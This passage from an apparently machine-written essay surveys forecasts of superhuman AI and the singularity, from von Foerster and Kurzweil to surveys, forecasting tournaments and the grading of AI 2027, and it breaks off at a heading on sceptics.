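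Readers can test such dates long before they arrive. On a curve of von Foerster's form with an exponent of 1, the annual growth rate is 1 divided by the number of years left, so a singularity in 2047 would require growth of about 5 percent a year now, 10 percent in 2037 and 20 percent in 2042. World output has recently grown by about 3 percent a year. Roodman's model allows for slow years, but each one makes an explosion by 2047 less likely.

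Choosing between a smooth curve and Hanson's steps depends on the weakest data, those from the distant past. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that estimates for the years before about 1500 are too unreliable to establish that growth was accelerating steadily. The clearest evidence of acceleration comes from the centuries around the industrial revolution, and a single large speed-up would explain it as well as steady acceleration would. If Garfinkel is right, the long data series make growth look regular but add little evidence that it was.

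### Kurzweil's chart of milestones

Kurzweil's best-known historical curve, a chart in *The Singularity Is Near*, plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line, so the gaps between milestones shrink steadily towards the present.

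Fisher and Severini describe the theory behind the chart, Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. In this theory, each technology grows quickly and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, but it also makes the next technology possible. Each new curve is steeper than the last, so overall progress stays exponential. Kurzweil extended this pattern back to the Big Bang and forward to a singularity in the mid-2040s.

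Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who had compiled many of the milestones that Kurzweil used, rejected this conclusion in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). He argued that the choice of milestones largely determines the shape of the curve. He also thought that progress as a whole would follow an S-curve, like the technologies that make it up. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so a good fit to past data doesn't show which curve progress is following.

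Selection alone can produce Kurzweil's line. If a writer knows of one important event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000 years ago, one from 100 and one from 10, the gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which make a straight line on Kurzweil's chart. People remember recent events in more detail than distant ones, and that is enough to explain the line, whatever the pace of history. A writer who chose events in the same way in 1900 would have drawn the same line, with the gaps shrinking towards 1900.

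Kurzweil anticipated the charge that he had picked events to suit his theory, so he plotted 15 lists from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. All of them showed the same trend. This answers the charge well, but it doesn't rule out a bias towards remembering recent events, because people living in the twentieth century compiled the lists. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who made a similar chart in 2006, warned that the acceleration might be an illusion caused by this bias. The chart also can't give a date in the 2040s, because it measures time backwards from the present and its gaps shrink towards the year in which someone draws it.

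In 2021 Modis wrote that the trend implied five new milestones over the previous twenty years, each as important as the internet or nuclear energy, and that none had occurred. His count also depends on judgment. Someone else might have included the gene-editing method CRISPR or the neural networks that led to today's AI, and it usually takes decades to see which inventions mattered most. There is no agreed rule for what counts as a milestone, so neither the chart nor Modis's test can show whether Kurzweil is right.

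### Whether AI could restore the feedback

*1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (Alexander, 2019) argues that growth stopped accelerating because greater wealth no longer produced more people, and so no longer produced more researchers at the old rate. AI could change this by converting money into researchers directly. The SSC Podcast (2019) version of the essay credits most of its good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

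In Kremer's model, p would then stand for people and AI systems together. Research makes the economy richer, a richer economy buys more computers, and the computers do more research. The mechanism is plausible, and in one respect it is stronger than the original, because AI systems can multiply faster than people. A company can make as many copies of a trained AI as it has chips to run them, whereas a new human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, and the human population never grew by much more than 2 percent a year.

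However, the loop closes only if the substitution is nearly complete, because any work that only people can do holds back the rest, and the number of people is barely growing. Computer purchases are limited too, because AI companies can increase their spending much faster than the economy grows only while that spending is a small part of the economy. After that, the loop can run no faster than AI makes the economy grow, and AI's effect on productivity is still hard to find in national figures.

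Even a complete repair would not restore the old dates. If AI now does one percent as much research as people do and its contribution doubles every year, it will match the human contribution in a little under seven years. If it now does 0.01 percent as much and its contribution doubles every two years, it will take almost 27 years. Two thousand years of population figures can't show which case is closer to the truth, because they record how quickly more food led to more children in farming societies. Roodman's median has the same weakness. If output does explode in about 2047 because AI has taken over research, the agreement with his model will be mostly luck, since the model contains no information about AI.

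## Early dates for superhuman machines

Before 2015, many people who predicted when superhuman machines would arrive gave a personal estimate, and some extended trends in computing power. Most did not fit a curve to history. Nearly all of the famous deadlines have now passed, although many lesser-known forecasts name years still to come. Muehlhauser (2016), writing for Open Philanthropy, tracked down the original texts of the best-known forecasts, and several are vaguer or less bold than the versions people usually quote.

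### The founders' forecasts

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in a 1957 talk that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Some early researchers cared about chess because they thought a program that played it superbly would have captured the core of human thinking.

Simon made his most famous forecast in 1960, although many people date it to 1965. He wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage says people would keep a comparative advantage in driving earth-moving equipment, in some kinds of problem solving and in serving customers face to face. But comparative advantage concerns which jobs are worth giving to a machine, and people can have it even if machines do every job better. The context therefore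 qualifies Simon's forecast about employment but not his technical forecast, which had clearly failed by 1980.

I. J. Good gave at least four different dates. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means 1972 to 1989. The estimate assumed that someone would build one within a century, which he thought likely. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978, at a cost of about $500 million. In 1965 he said an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to arrive before 2000, and by 1970 he expected it in about 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1962 and 1970 his central date moved 16 years later, an average of two years per year.

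Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. In a 1970 *Life* magazine article, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as predicting something much bolder, a machine as intelligent as an average person in three to eight years. This quotation is poor evidence of what AI researchers expected. Minsky denied it as soon as he saw it in print, and later called it "made up". Darrach also gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald, and a researcher who had spent time with Darrach said the journalist described robot demonstrations he never saw.

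Minsky later said he had shared the view of his colleague John McCarthy, who estimated that such machines were between four and four hundred years away. Muehlhauser found no record of either man saying so before 1977, so Minsky may have remembered his earlier view as more cautious than it was. The range probably contains the right date, but it is too wide to be useful for planning.

After about 1973 the founders' failures made researchers cautious. The largest search for old forecasts found only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, all based on computing power. The search missed Solomonoff's 1985 article, which estimated when AI would pass a series of milestones, ending with machines far more capable than one person. Still, hardly anyone published a date in those two decades, so the common joke that AI has always been twenty years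 away doesn't fit them.

### The forecasts and their deadlines

Forecasts with dates became common again in the 1990s, when a small group of futurists began discussing the singularity on internet mailing lists. The table lists the main forecasts from both periods. It takes its wording for Moravec, for Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast and for Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing, from The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects failed forecasts.

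| Forecaster | Made | Deadline | Claim | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1957 | 1967 | A computer is world chess champion | Missed by 30 years |
| Good | 1959 | 1972–1989 | A "really useful artificial brain" | Missed |
| Simon | 1960 | 1980 | Machines can do any human work | Missed |
| Good | 1962 | 1978 | A machine designs better machines, and science explodes | Missed |
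| Good | 1965 | 2000 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | Missed |
| Minsky | 1967 | About 1997 | The problem of AI is "substantially solved" | Missed, if a generation is 30 years |
| Good | 1970 | 1984–2004 | An ultraintelligent machine | Missed |
| Minsky, according to *Life* | 1970 | 1973–1978 | Average human intelligence | Missed, but Minsky denied saying it |
| Moravec | 1988 | About 2010 | Computers with humanlike abilities | Missed |
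| Vinge | 1993 | 2023 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Missed |
| Vinge | 1993 | 2005–2030 | The same; he would be surprised by a date outside this range | Open |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | 2021 | A singularity, through machines that think ever faster | Missed |
| Bostrom | 1998 | 2033 | Superhuman AI | Open |
| Yudkowsky | 2001 | 2005–2020 | Self-improving AI "going critical", probably in 2008 or 2010 | Missed |
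| Hawkins | 2005 | 2020 | Genuinely intelligent machines; he would be surprised by a later date | Missed, though "genuinely" is vague |
| Ben Goertzel | 2006 | 2016 | A singularity "if we really try" | Not reached; condition untested |
| J. Storrs Hall | 2011 | 2021 | AI replaces scientists and other thinking professions | Missed |

Goertzel, an AI researcher who hoped to develop AI inside virtual worlds such as Second Life, is the hardest to score because his forecast was conditional on effort. According to *anticipating the singularity* (2008), he gave a talk called "Ten years to the Singularity if we really try" and followed it a year later with "Nine years to the Singularity if we really really try", which kept the deadline at 2016. No singularity had occurred by then, but supporters could say that nobody had tried hard enough, and someone would have had to fund the plan properly to find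 out whether it worked.

### Vinge's two deadlines

Vinge presented his paper at the end of March 1993, so his thirty years ran out in March 2023. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions marks the forecast as failed on that basis, which is fair because no AI of early 2023 was smarter than people in general. But the archive leaves out the range Vinge gave for how wrong he thought his date could be, and the later limit of that range is still four years away. The earlier limit, 2005, has held, so Vinge was right to think that Good's dates, which all fell before then, were too soon.

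In the abstract of his paper, Vinge makes a weaker claim, that people would have the "technological means" to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. If AI surpasses people by 2030 with methods that researchers already had in 2023, one could argue that the means arrived on time, though nobody could have checked this in 2023.

Vinge still considered his range of dates reasonable in a comment added to the essay in 2003, which is included in the reprint, Vinge (2013), *Technological Singularity*. Friends kept asking whether the world was on schedule, and in notes for a conference talk, Vinge (2010), *The Technological Singularity*, he answered that it was.

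His strictest test, also in the 2010 notes, requires creatures that "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is just as demanding. AI has not passed this test. In 2026 it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and settled the exponent of matrix multiplication, but the leading AI companies still rely on human researchers, who would have nothing to contribute if AI surpassed people at all intellectual work.

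Vinge's 1993 paper also contains a looser test, since he counted people who work very closely with computers as a possible form of superhuman intelligence. A mathematician with the AI of 2026 can prove things that no mathematician could prove alone, but Vinge must have meant something more. He wrote that in 1993 a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test, and if that had been enough, the event would have come twelve years before his range began. He called an "intellectual runaway" the essence of the singularity, and a doubling of the pace of research at one company, as METR estimated for Anthropic, does not yet amount to that.

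Superhuman skill in one field can't be enough either, since Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 and Vinge was still waiting for the event in 2010. The proofs of 2026 are therefore not Vinge's event, but they make it more likely to come by 2030, because mathematics is far broader than chess and much closer to the work of designing better machines.

A slow transition could make Vinge's range impossible to score. In his 2003 comments he distinguished a "hard takeoff", which takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", which takes decades or even more than a century. A hard takeoff would have an obvious date, but if AI passes people in one kind of work after another over thirty years, historians will disagree about the year it became superhuman, much as they disagree about when the Industrial Revolution began.

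Unusually for a forecaster, Vinge also described what he would expect to see if his forecast failed. In 1993 he thought that if single neurons turned out to be far more powerful than most researchers believed, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the design of increasingly complex chips. Computing per dollar has grown more slowly than Kurzweil expected, but it has not levelled off.

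By 2003 Vinge thought the strongest argument against a singularity was that programmers might never learn to organise increasingly powerful hardware. He proposed a half-serious law under which software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Even under such a law, software improves steadily if hardware improves exponentially. Chess programs roughly followed this pattern and eventually surpassed every human player.

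### What Armstrong and Sotala found

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) was the first large study of such forecasts. Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then called the Singularity Institute, had collected 257 predictions about AI from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the year by which AI was 50 percent likely if the forecaster gave probabilities.

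The dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between forecasts were common. Armstrong and colleagues later calculated a standard deviation of 26 years, excluding dates after 2100. But more than a third of the forecasts (34 of 95) predicted AI in 16 to 25 years. If forecasters had spread their dates evenly over the next fifty years, only a fifth would have fallen in that range. A popular explanation is that such a date is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important but too distant for anyone to prove the researcher wrong within a career.

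The data fit this explanation, but they fit others too. Someone who thinks AI has a 3 percent chance of arriving in any given year will always give a median date about 23 years away, without being dishonest or irrational. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes more generally that some reasonable estimates look the same after time has passed. A receding date shows only that the forecaster has seen no evidence that AI is getting closer.

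The study's most quoted finding, that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column showing who was an expert. The study had instead used a column recording how each forecast was made, in which 62 of the 95 entries were labelled "expert authority". That label covered experts who gave no reasons and outsiders who relied on experts. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public. The 2014 paper by Armstrong and colleagues had already repeated the finding.

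AI Impacts, the research project for which Katja Grace wrote, sorted the forecasters by occupation instead. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives these medians for forecasts made since 2000:

| Group | Number of forecasters | Median year for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

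In Armstrong's re-analysis, 54 percent of AGI researchers' forecasts fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent of those by other AI researchers, although the groups are very small. People who try to build general intelligence may know more about how near it is, or perhaps only people who already think it is near choose that career. The medians don't show which explanation is right, and the predicted dates haven't arrived yet.

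AI Impacts also cut the collection from 95 forecasts to 65 by removing duplicates, forecasts that were not about general AI, repeated forecasts by one person within ten years, and surveys that the original had counted as single predictions. The median date for human-level AI, taken as the year by which it is more likely than not to exist, was 2037. The remaining sample was still not representative. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of the forecasts in it came from three sources: the first AI scientists, the futurists of the 1990s mailing lists, and a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

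### Whether people predict AI just before they die

Critics also accuse forecasters of choosing dates early enough to save their own lives. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces the idea to Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who collected public predictions that people would one day copy their minds into computers. The predicted dates matched the years the forecasters would turn seventy. Kelly reported that the data no longer existed, so nobody can check the match.

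The law fails for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 forecasts, and only 12 of these put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait is even clearer evidence. It would be close to −1 if everyone expected AI in the year of their own death, because a forecaster ten years older than another would expect it ten years sooner. In the corrected data it is −0.017. A weaker version of the law, that people expect AI at some point within their lives, also fails. If a lifetime is counted as 80 years, only 31 of 65 forecasts fell within the forecaster's lifetime.

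AI Impacts adds that human-level AI would not by itself save anyone from dying, whereas copying a mind or a singularity might, so the law could still hold for predictions about those two. Even then, it would explain why someone wanted a date to be true without showing that the date was wrong.

### What the missed dates show

Until an invention arrives, every forecast whose deadline has passed is wrong. On the day before the first aeroplane flew, every expired prediction of powered flight had failed, but those failures gave no indication of whether an aeroplane would fly the next day. If superhuman machines ever arrive, a long series of failed forecasts will therefore precede them, provided that people begin forecasting early enough.

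Missed dates can raise both the chance that human-level AI will arrive soon and the chance that it will arrive late or never. Suppose that in 1960 someone gave it a 5 percent chance of arriving in each of the next ten decades and a 50 percent chance of not arriving by 2060. If six decades then pass without it, the chance for each remaining decade rises from 5 to 7 percent, because fewer decades are left, and the chance that it won't arrive by 2060 rises from 50 to 71 percent. How much a miss should discourage anyone depends on how likely they thought failure was at the start. The example assumes that the person learns nothing else in sixty years, but what machines can now do is much better evidence than the number of missed dates.

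Armstrong and Sotala drew a stronger conclusion from the 15 forecasts in their collection that had already failed. They thought newer forecasts probably contained the same errors, because the failed ones looked much like the whole collection. AI Impacts objects that failed forecasts are bound to have unusually short timelines. If three people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years in each of 1990, 2000 and 2010, three forecasts would have failed by 2015, two of 10 years and one of 20. The failed forecasts would average about 13 years and the whole set 20, even though forecasting habits had not changed. If the two groups look alike in a real collection, the newer forecasters must have been behaving differently from the older ones.

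People also remember bold forecasts better than cautious ones. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* lists several reasons why public forecasts skew early. Someone who expects AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and optimists are more likely to become AI researchers. People who collect predictions can add to the bias. The original collection counted Kurzweil's side of a bet about 2029 as a prediction but left out Mitch Kapor, who bet against him. AI Impacts estimates from comparisons with surveys that these biases make the median public forecast less than a decade too early.

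In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. Of these, 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said more than 50. Almost three quarters therefore avoided the mistake that Simon and Minsky had made in their famous predictions a few years earlier. By contrast, all six published statements from before 1980 in the AI Impacts collection predicted AI in less than 30 years.

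The missed dates show overconfidence. The ranges that Good gave in 1959 and 1970 and Yudkowsky gave in 2001 were 15 to 20 years wide, and superhuman machines appeared in none of them. If 80 percent confidence in each range had been justified, and the three forecasts had been independent, the chance of missing all three would have been less than 1 percent. They were not fully independent, because two were Good's, but ranges this narrow were still unjustified. Anyone who now gives a narrow range based on personal judgment risks the same overconfidence, whether the date is early or late.

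Researchers' dates remained unstable long after the founders' time. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) resurveyed 49 machine-learning researchers who had first answered in 2016. In a little over three years, the group's combined 50 percent date had moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few respondents, the change could be due to chance, but sampling error that large would also be a reason to put little trust in the year.

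The reasons the early forecasts failed matter more than the number that failed, because many of the founders' errors came from one assumption. They thought ordinary thinking would be easy to program because harder-looking work, such as advanced calculation, had been. Their misses are therefore closer to one mistake than to ten. They also assumed, mostly without saying so, that a brain wastes nearly all its capacity. The IBM 701, a leading computer of the early 1950s, had 73,728 bits of memory, or about nine kilobytes. A graphics card from 2025 has more than three million times as much.

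The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that language depends on context in ways that the programs of the day could not handle, and that AI researchers kept mistaking a first success for the start of steady progress. Muehlhauser, who had expected the critique to be weak, judged it largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. The mathematician Claude Shannon said in 1961 that tasks such as recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, in which groups of components work together and no single part has an easily described job. His description fits the neural networks that now do both tasks fairly well. The failure of hand-written programs is therefore weak evidence against forecasts based on trained networks.

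Armstrong and Sotala suggested another reason why later forecasts might do better. They distinguished progress that comes from "grind", meaning more money and steady work, from progress that needs "insight", which nobody can schedule. Their example of a problem whose solution no one could date was the Riemann hypothesis. Much of the recent progress in AI has come from larger training runs, a form of grind, and forecasters can test their estimates of spending and computing power every year. Simon and Good could not check their forecasts this way. But new methods such as reasoning models also contributed to recent progress, and forecasts that depend on another new method still involve guessing when an insight will come.

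## Forecasts made since 2020

Most forecasts made since 2020 have underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would grow, whereas the founders of AI expected too much too soon. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of progress with several groups' predictions. Todd found that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it, and only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic.

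Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. In August 2025 he predicted that the best AI score on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, would be 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. The best score was 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

He gives two reasons for the error. Progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. While scores are low, steady progress multiplies them, so the same amount of progress that raises a score from 2 to 4 percent would raise a score of 10 percent to 20. He had expected about 12.

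Todd chose his comparisons after seeing the results, which could exaggerate the pattern. Surveys and panels that fixed their questions in advance are better evidence.

### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey, of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities for a milestone. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50 percent after 22 years for proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, and after 27 years, in about 2050, for solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem.

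Todd reports that in a similar survey of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024, the median forecast for a problem of that rank was about 2054. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists two Millennium problems, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, among those that mathematicians have since resolved with substantial help from AI. The Navier–Stokes solution came in September 2026, less than two years after researchers had forecast a wait of about 30 years.

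The researchers' forecasts for AI in general had already begun to shift earlier. In 2016 their combined forecast was a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. In 2022 the date was only a year earlier, 2060, but in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it was 2047.

The wording of a question can change the date even more. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents how likely success was by given years, and the other half by what year success would reach given probabilities. The 50 percent date was 34 years away with the first wording and 17 with the second. Nobody knows which is more accurate, so the published date combines the two.

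Wording may also explain why the same survey's forecast for the automation of every occupation was 69 years later than its forecast for every task. For both questions, respondents were told to ignore whether businesses would adopt the technology, and a machine that can do every task should be able to do nearly every job. Grace and colleagues therefore suspect a framing effect, though they acknowledge that some respondents may have considered adoption anyway.

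### Tournaments and panels

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held a tournament for 169 superforecasters and specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions that have since resolved. Four of them concerned AI, and the table gives the chance that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

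| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 mathematics olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Language models produced all four results, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. The forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as was actually captured, and hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

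The Institute also found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions and their beliefs about risks by 2100, so the scores don't show who is right about the distant future.

Since 2025 the Institute has surveyed a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The median for 2027 was 10 percent, which results in a Brier penalty of 0.81 out of a possible 1. Todd gave 7 percent and did slightly worse. The experts disagreed widely. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of them gave 81 percent for 2040 and another quarter gave 30 percent.

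A stricter question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), may still be open. It requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Peer review can take years, so a forecaster can be wrong about the mathematics long before their score reflects the error.

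Panels have also underestimated AI's skill at programming. METR measures this by the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May the median expert expected an 80 percent time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd, who dates this progress to April, says most people had not expected three hours until the end of the year. The result was 18 minutes short of the experts' figure, with more than seven months left in the year.

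Even specialists who follow these figures closely were too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the 50 percent time horizon, then about five hours, would reach 24 hours by December. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours. By March, Cotra had raised the forecast to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). But METR had few tasks long enough to challenge Opus 4.6, so its estimate had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The errors in such forecasts become harder to measure as fewer tasks remain that challenge the models.

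People who already expected rapid progress did better. Epoch AI scored 421 people who had forecast AI's progress for 2025, half of whom expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a human expert baseline scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
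| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

One-year forecasts were fairly accurate, but they missed by wide margins on security and revenue. Forecasters in the group who expected human-level machines before 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. Two forecasters can agree about next year's test scores but differ by decades on when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about how much the tests matter.

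The standing panel still expects AGI much later than most people at AI companies do. It defines AGI as a commercial AI that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert thought there was an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If they did, the median expert expected that agreement in about 2050. Together, these answers imply about a 40 percent chance of agreement by 2050.

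### Three detailed scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. This year-by-year story anticipated models that reason by writing out intermediate steps, training runs costing $100 million and sweeping American controls on chip exports. Kokotajlo expected AI to match expert players of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but Meta's Cicero reached the top tenth of players in an online league sooner, in 2022. He also expected AI to change society faster than it has. In his story, the internet of 2026 is divided into territories with their own AI-driven censorship and propaganda, but the real internet has not divided so completely.

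Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He expected effective compute to grow about tenfold a year, half of it from hardware and half from better algorithms. Measured growth has been close to that, at 11- or 12-fold. He also called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", and that deadline is another year away.

Aschenbrenner was most clearly wrong about open models, whose weights anyone can download. He expected them to fall behind as American companies kept their best methods secret, but the best Chinese open models are only some months behind the leaders. The very best models are still proprietary, but Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the laboratories assumed that secrecy would give America a lasting lead.

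*AI 2027* (2025) is easier to grade because Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors included many numerical predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) gives each measure a pace multiplier, where 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario has a leading AI company valued at $500 billion two months after publication. OpenAI took about six months to reach that value, which gives a multiplier of roughly a third.

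Progress across the combined measures was about 65 percent as fast as the scenario predicted. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were well behind, at 74.5 percent in mid-2025 compared with a predicted 85 percent, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead. In July 2026 a preliminary update raised the estimate of the overall pace to about 75 percent, and the following month *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of 70 to 90 percent.

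The scenario ends with superintelligence at the end of 2027, 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, it would take 51 months and end in mid-2029. At 75 percent, it would take 44 months and end in late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected a date somewhat later than mid-2029 because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow.

The forecasters graded their own work and had some freedom in how they did so. They averaged within categories first. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75 percent, and taking the median would have given 84 percent. They also had two versions of the time-horizon forecast to grade, because the graph they first published contained an error. Progress was on pace with the curve they said they had intended (1.04) but well behind the published one (0.66). They disclosed all this and preferred the less flattering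 average, so there is little sign that they favoured themselves, but an outside grader should use the published graph.

Their forecasts of the real world have moved more than the grades. They define an "automated coder" as AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their dates for it forward by more than a year, mainly because time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. Their medians moved again in August:

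| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

For one of the August methods, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. If AI had made programmers only 1.2 times as fast in August, the same calculation would give May 2029. With the original twofold speedup but a doubling time of 3.5 months, it would give November 2027.

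Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts again in November because METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. This milestone, which is harder than the automated coder, requires AI researchers that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. A week later, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive within a year.

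Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, which would put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of so large a speedup by November below 4 percent. If METR is right, the forecast was again too slow. But METR's evidence is largely redacted, so new dates that depend on it are less secure than the size of the change suggests.

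### Company leaders

Todd suggests that when the head of an AI company says something will happen in six months, it should be expected in six to 18 months, which is up to three times as long as predicted. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 made a far larger error about mathematics, overestimating the wait by a factor of about 17.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, is harsher. It marks three claims by company heads about 2025 as missed. Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce.

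The two verdicts differ partly because the website checks whether a prediction came true by its deadline, while Todd measures how late it was, and partly because the website collects the "loudest" predictions. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so Amodei's claim came true there within about the delay Todd allows, although Amodei did not limit it to those companies. Musk's claim was further off, since people still do much intellectual work better than any AI a year after his deadline. He has since predicted AGI by the end of 2026, which is less than four weeks away.

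Altman's claim about agents joining the workforce should be graded by the same standard as a similar claim in *AI 2027*, which described AI in 2025 as working "more like employees". Lifland and Kokotajlo graded that passage "fairly accurate", citing Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025. By that standard, the agents Altman described had also joined the workforce. But he had added that they might materially change companies' output, and no such effect was visible in 2025. The fairest grade for both claims is that they were right about programming and premature about other work.

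### Sceptics

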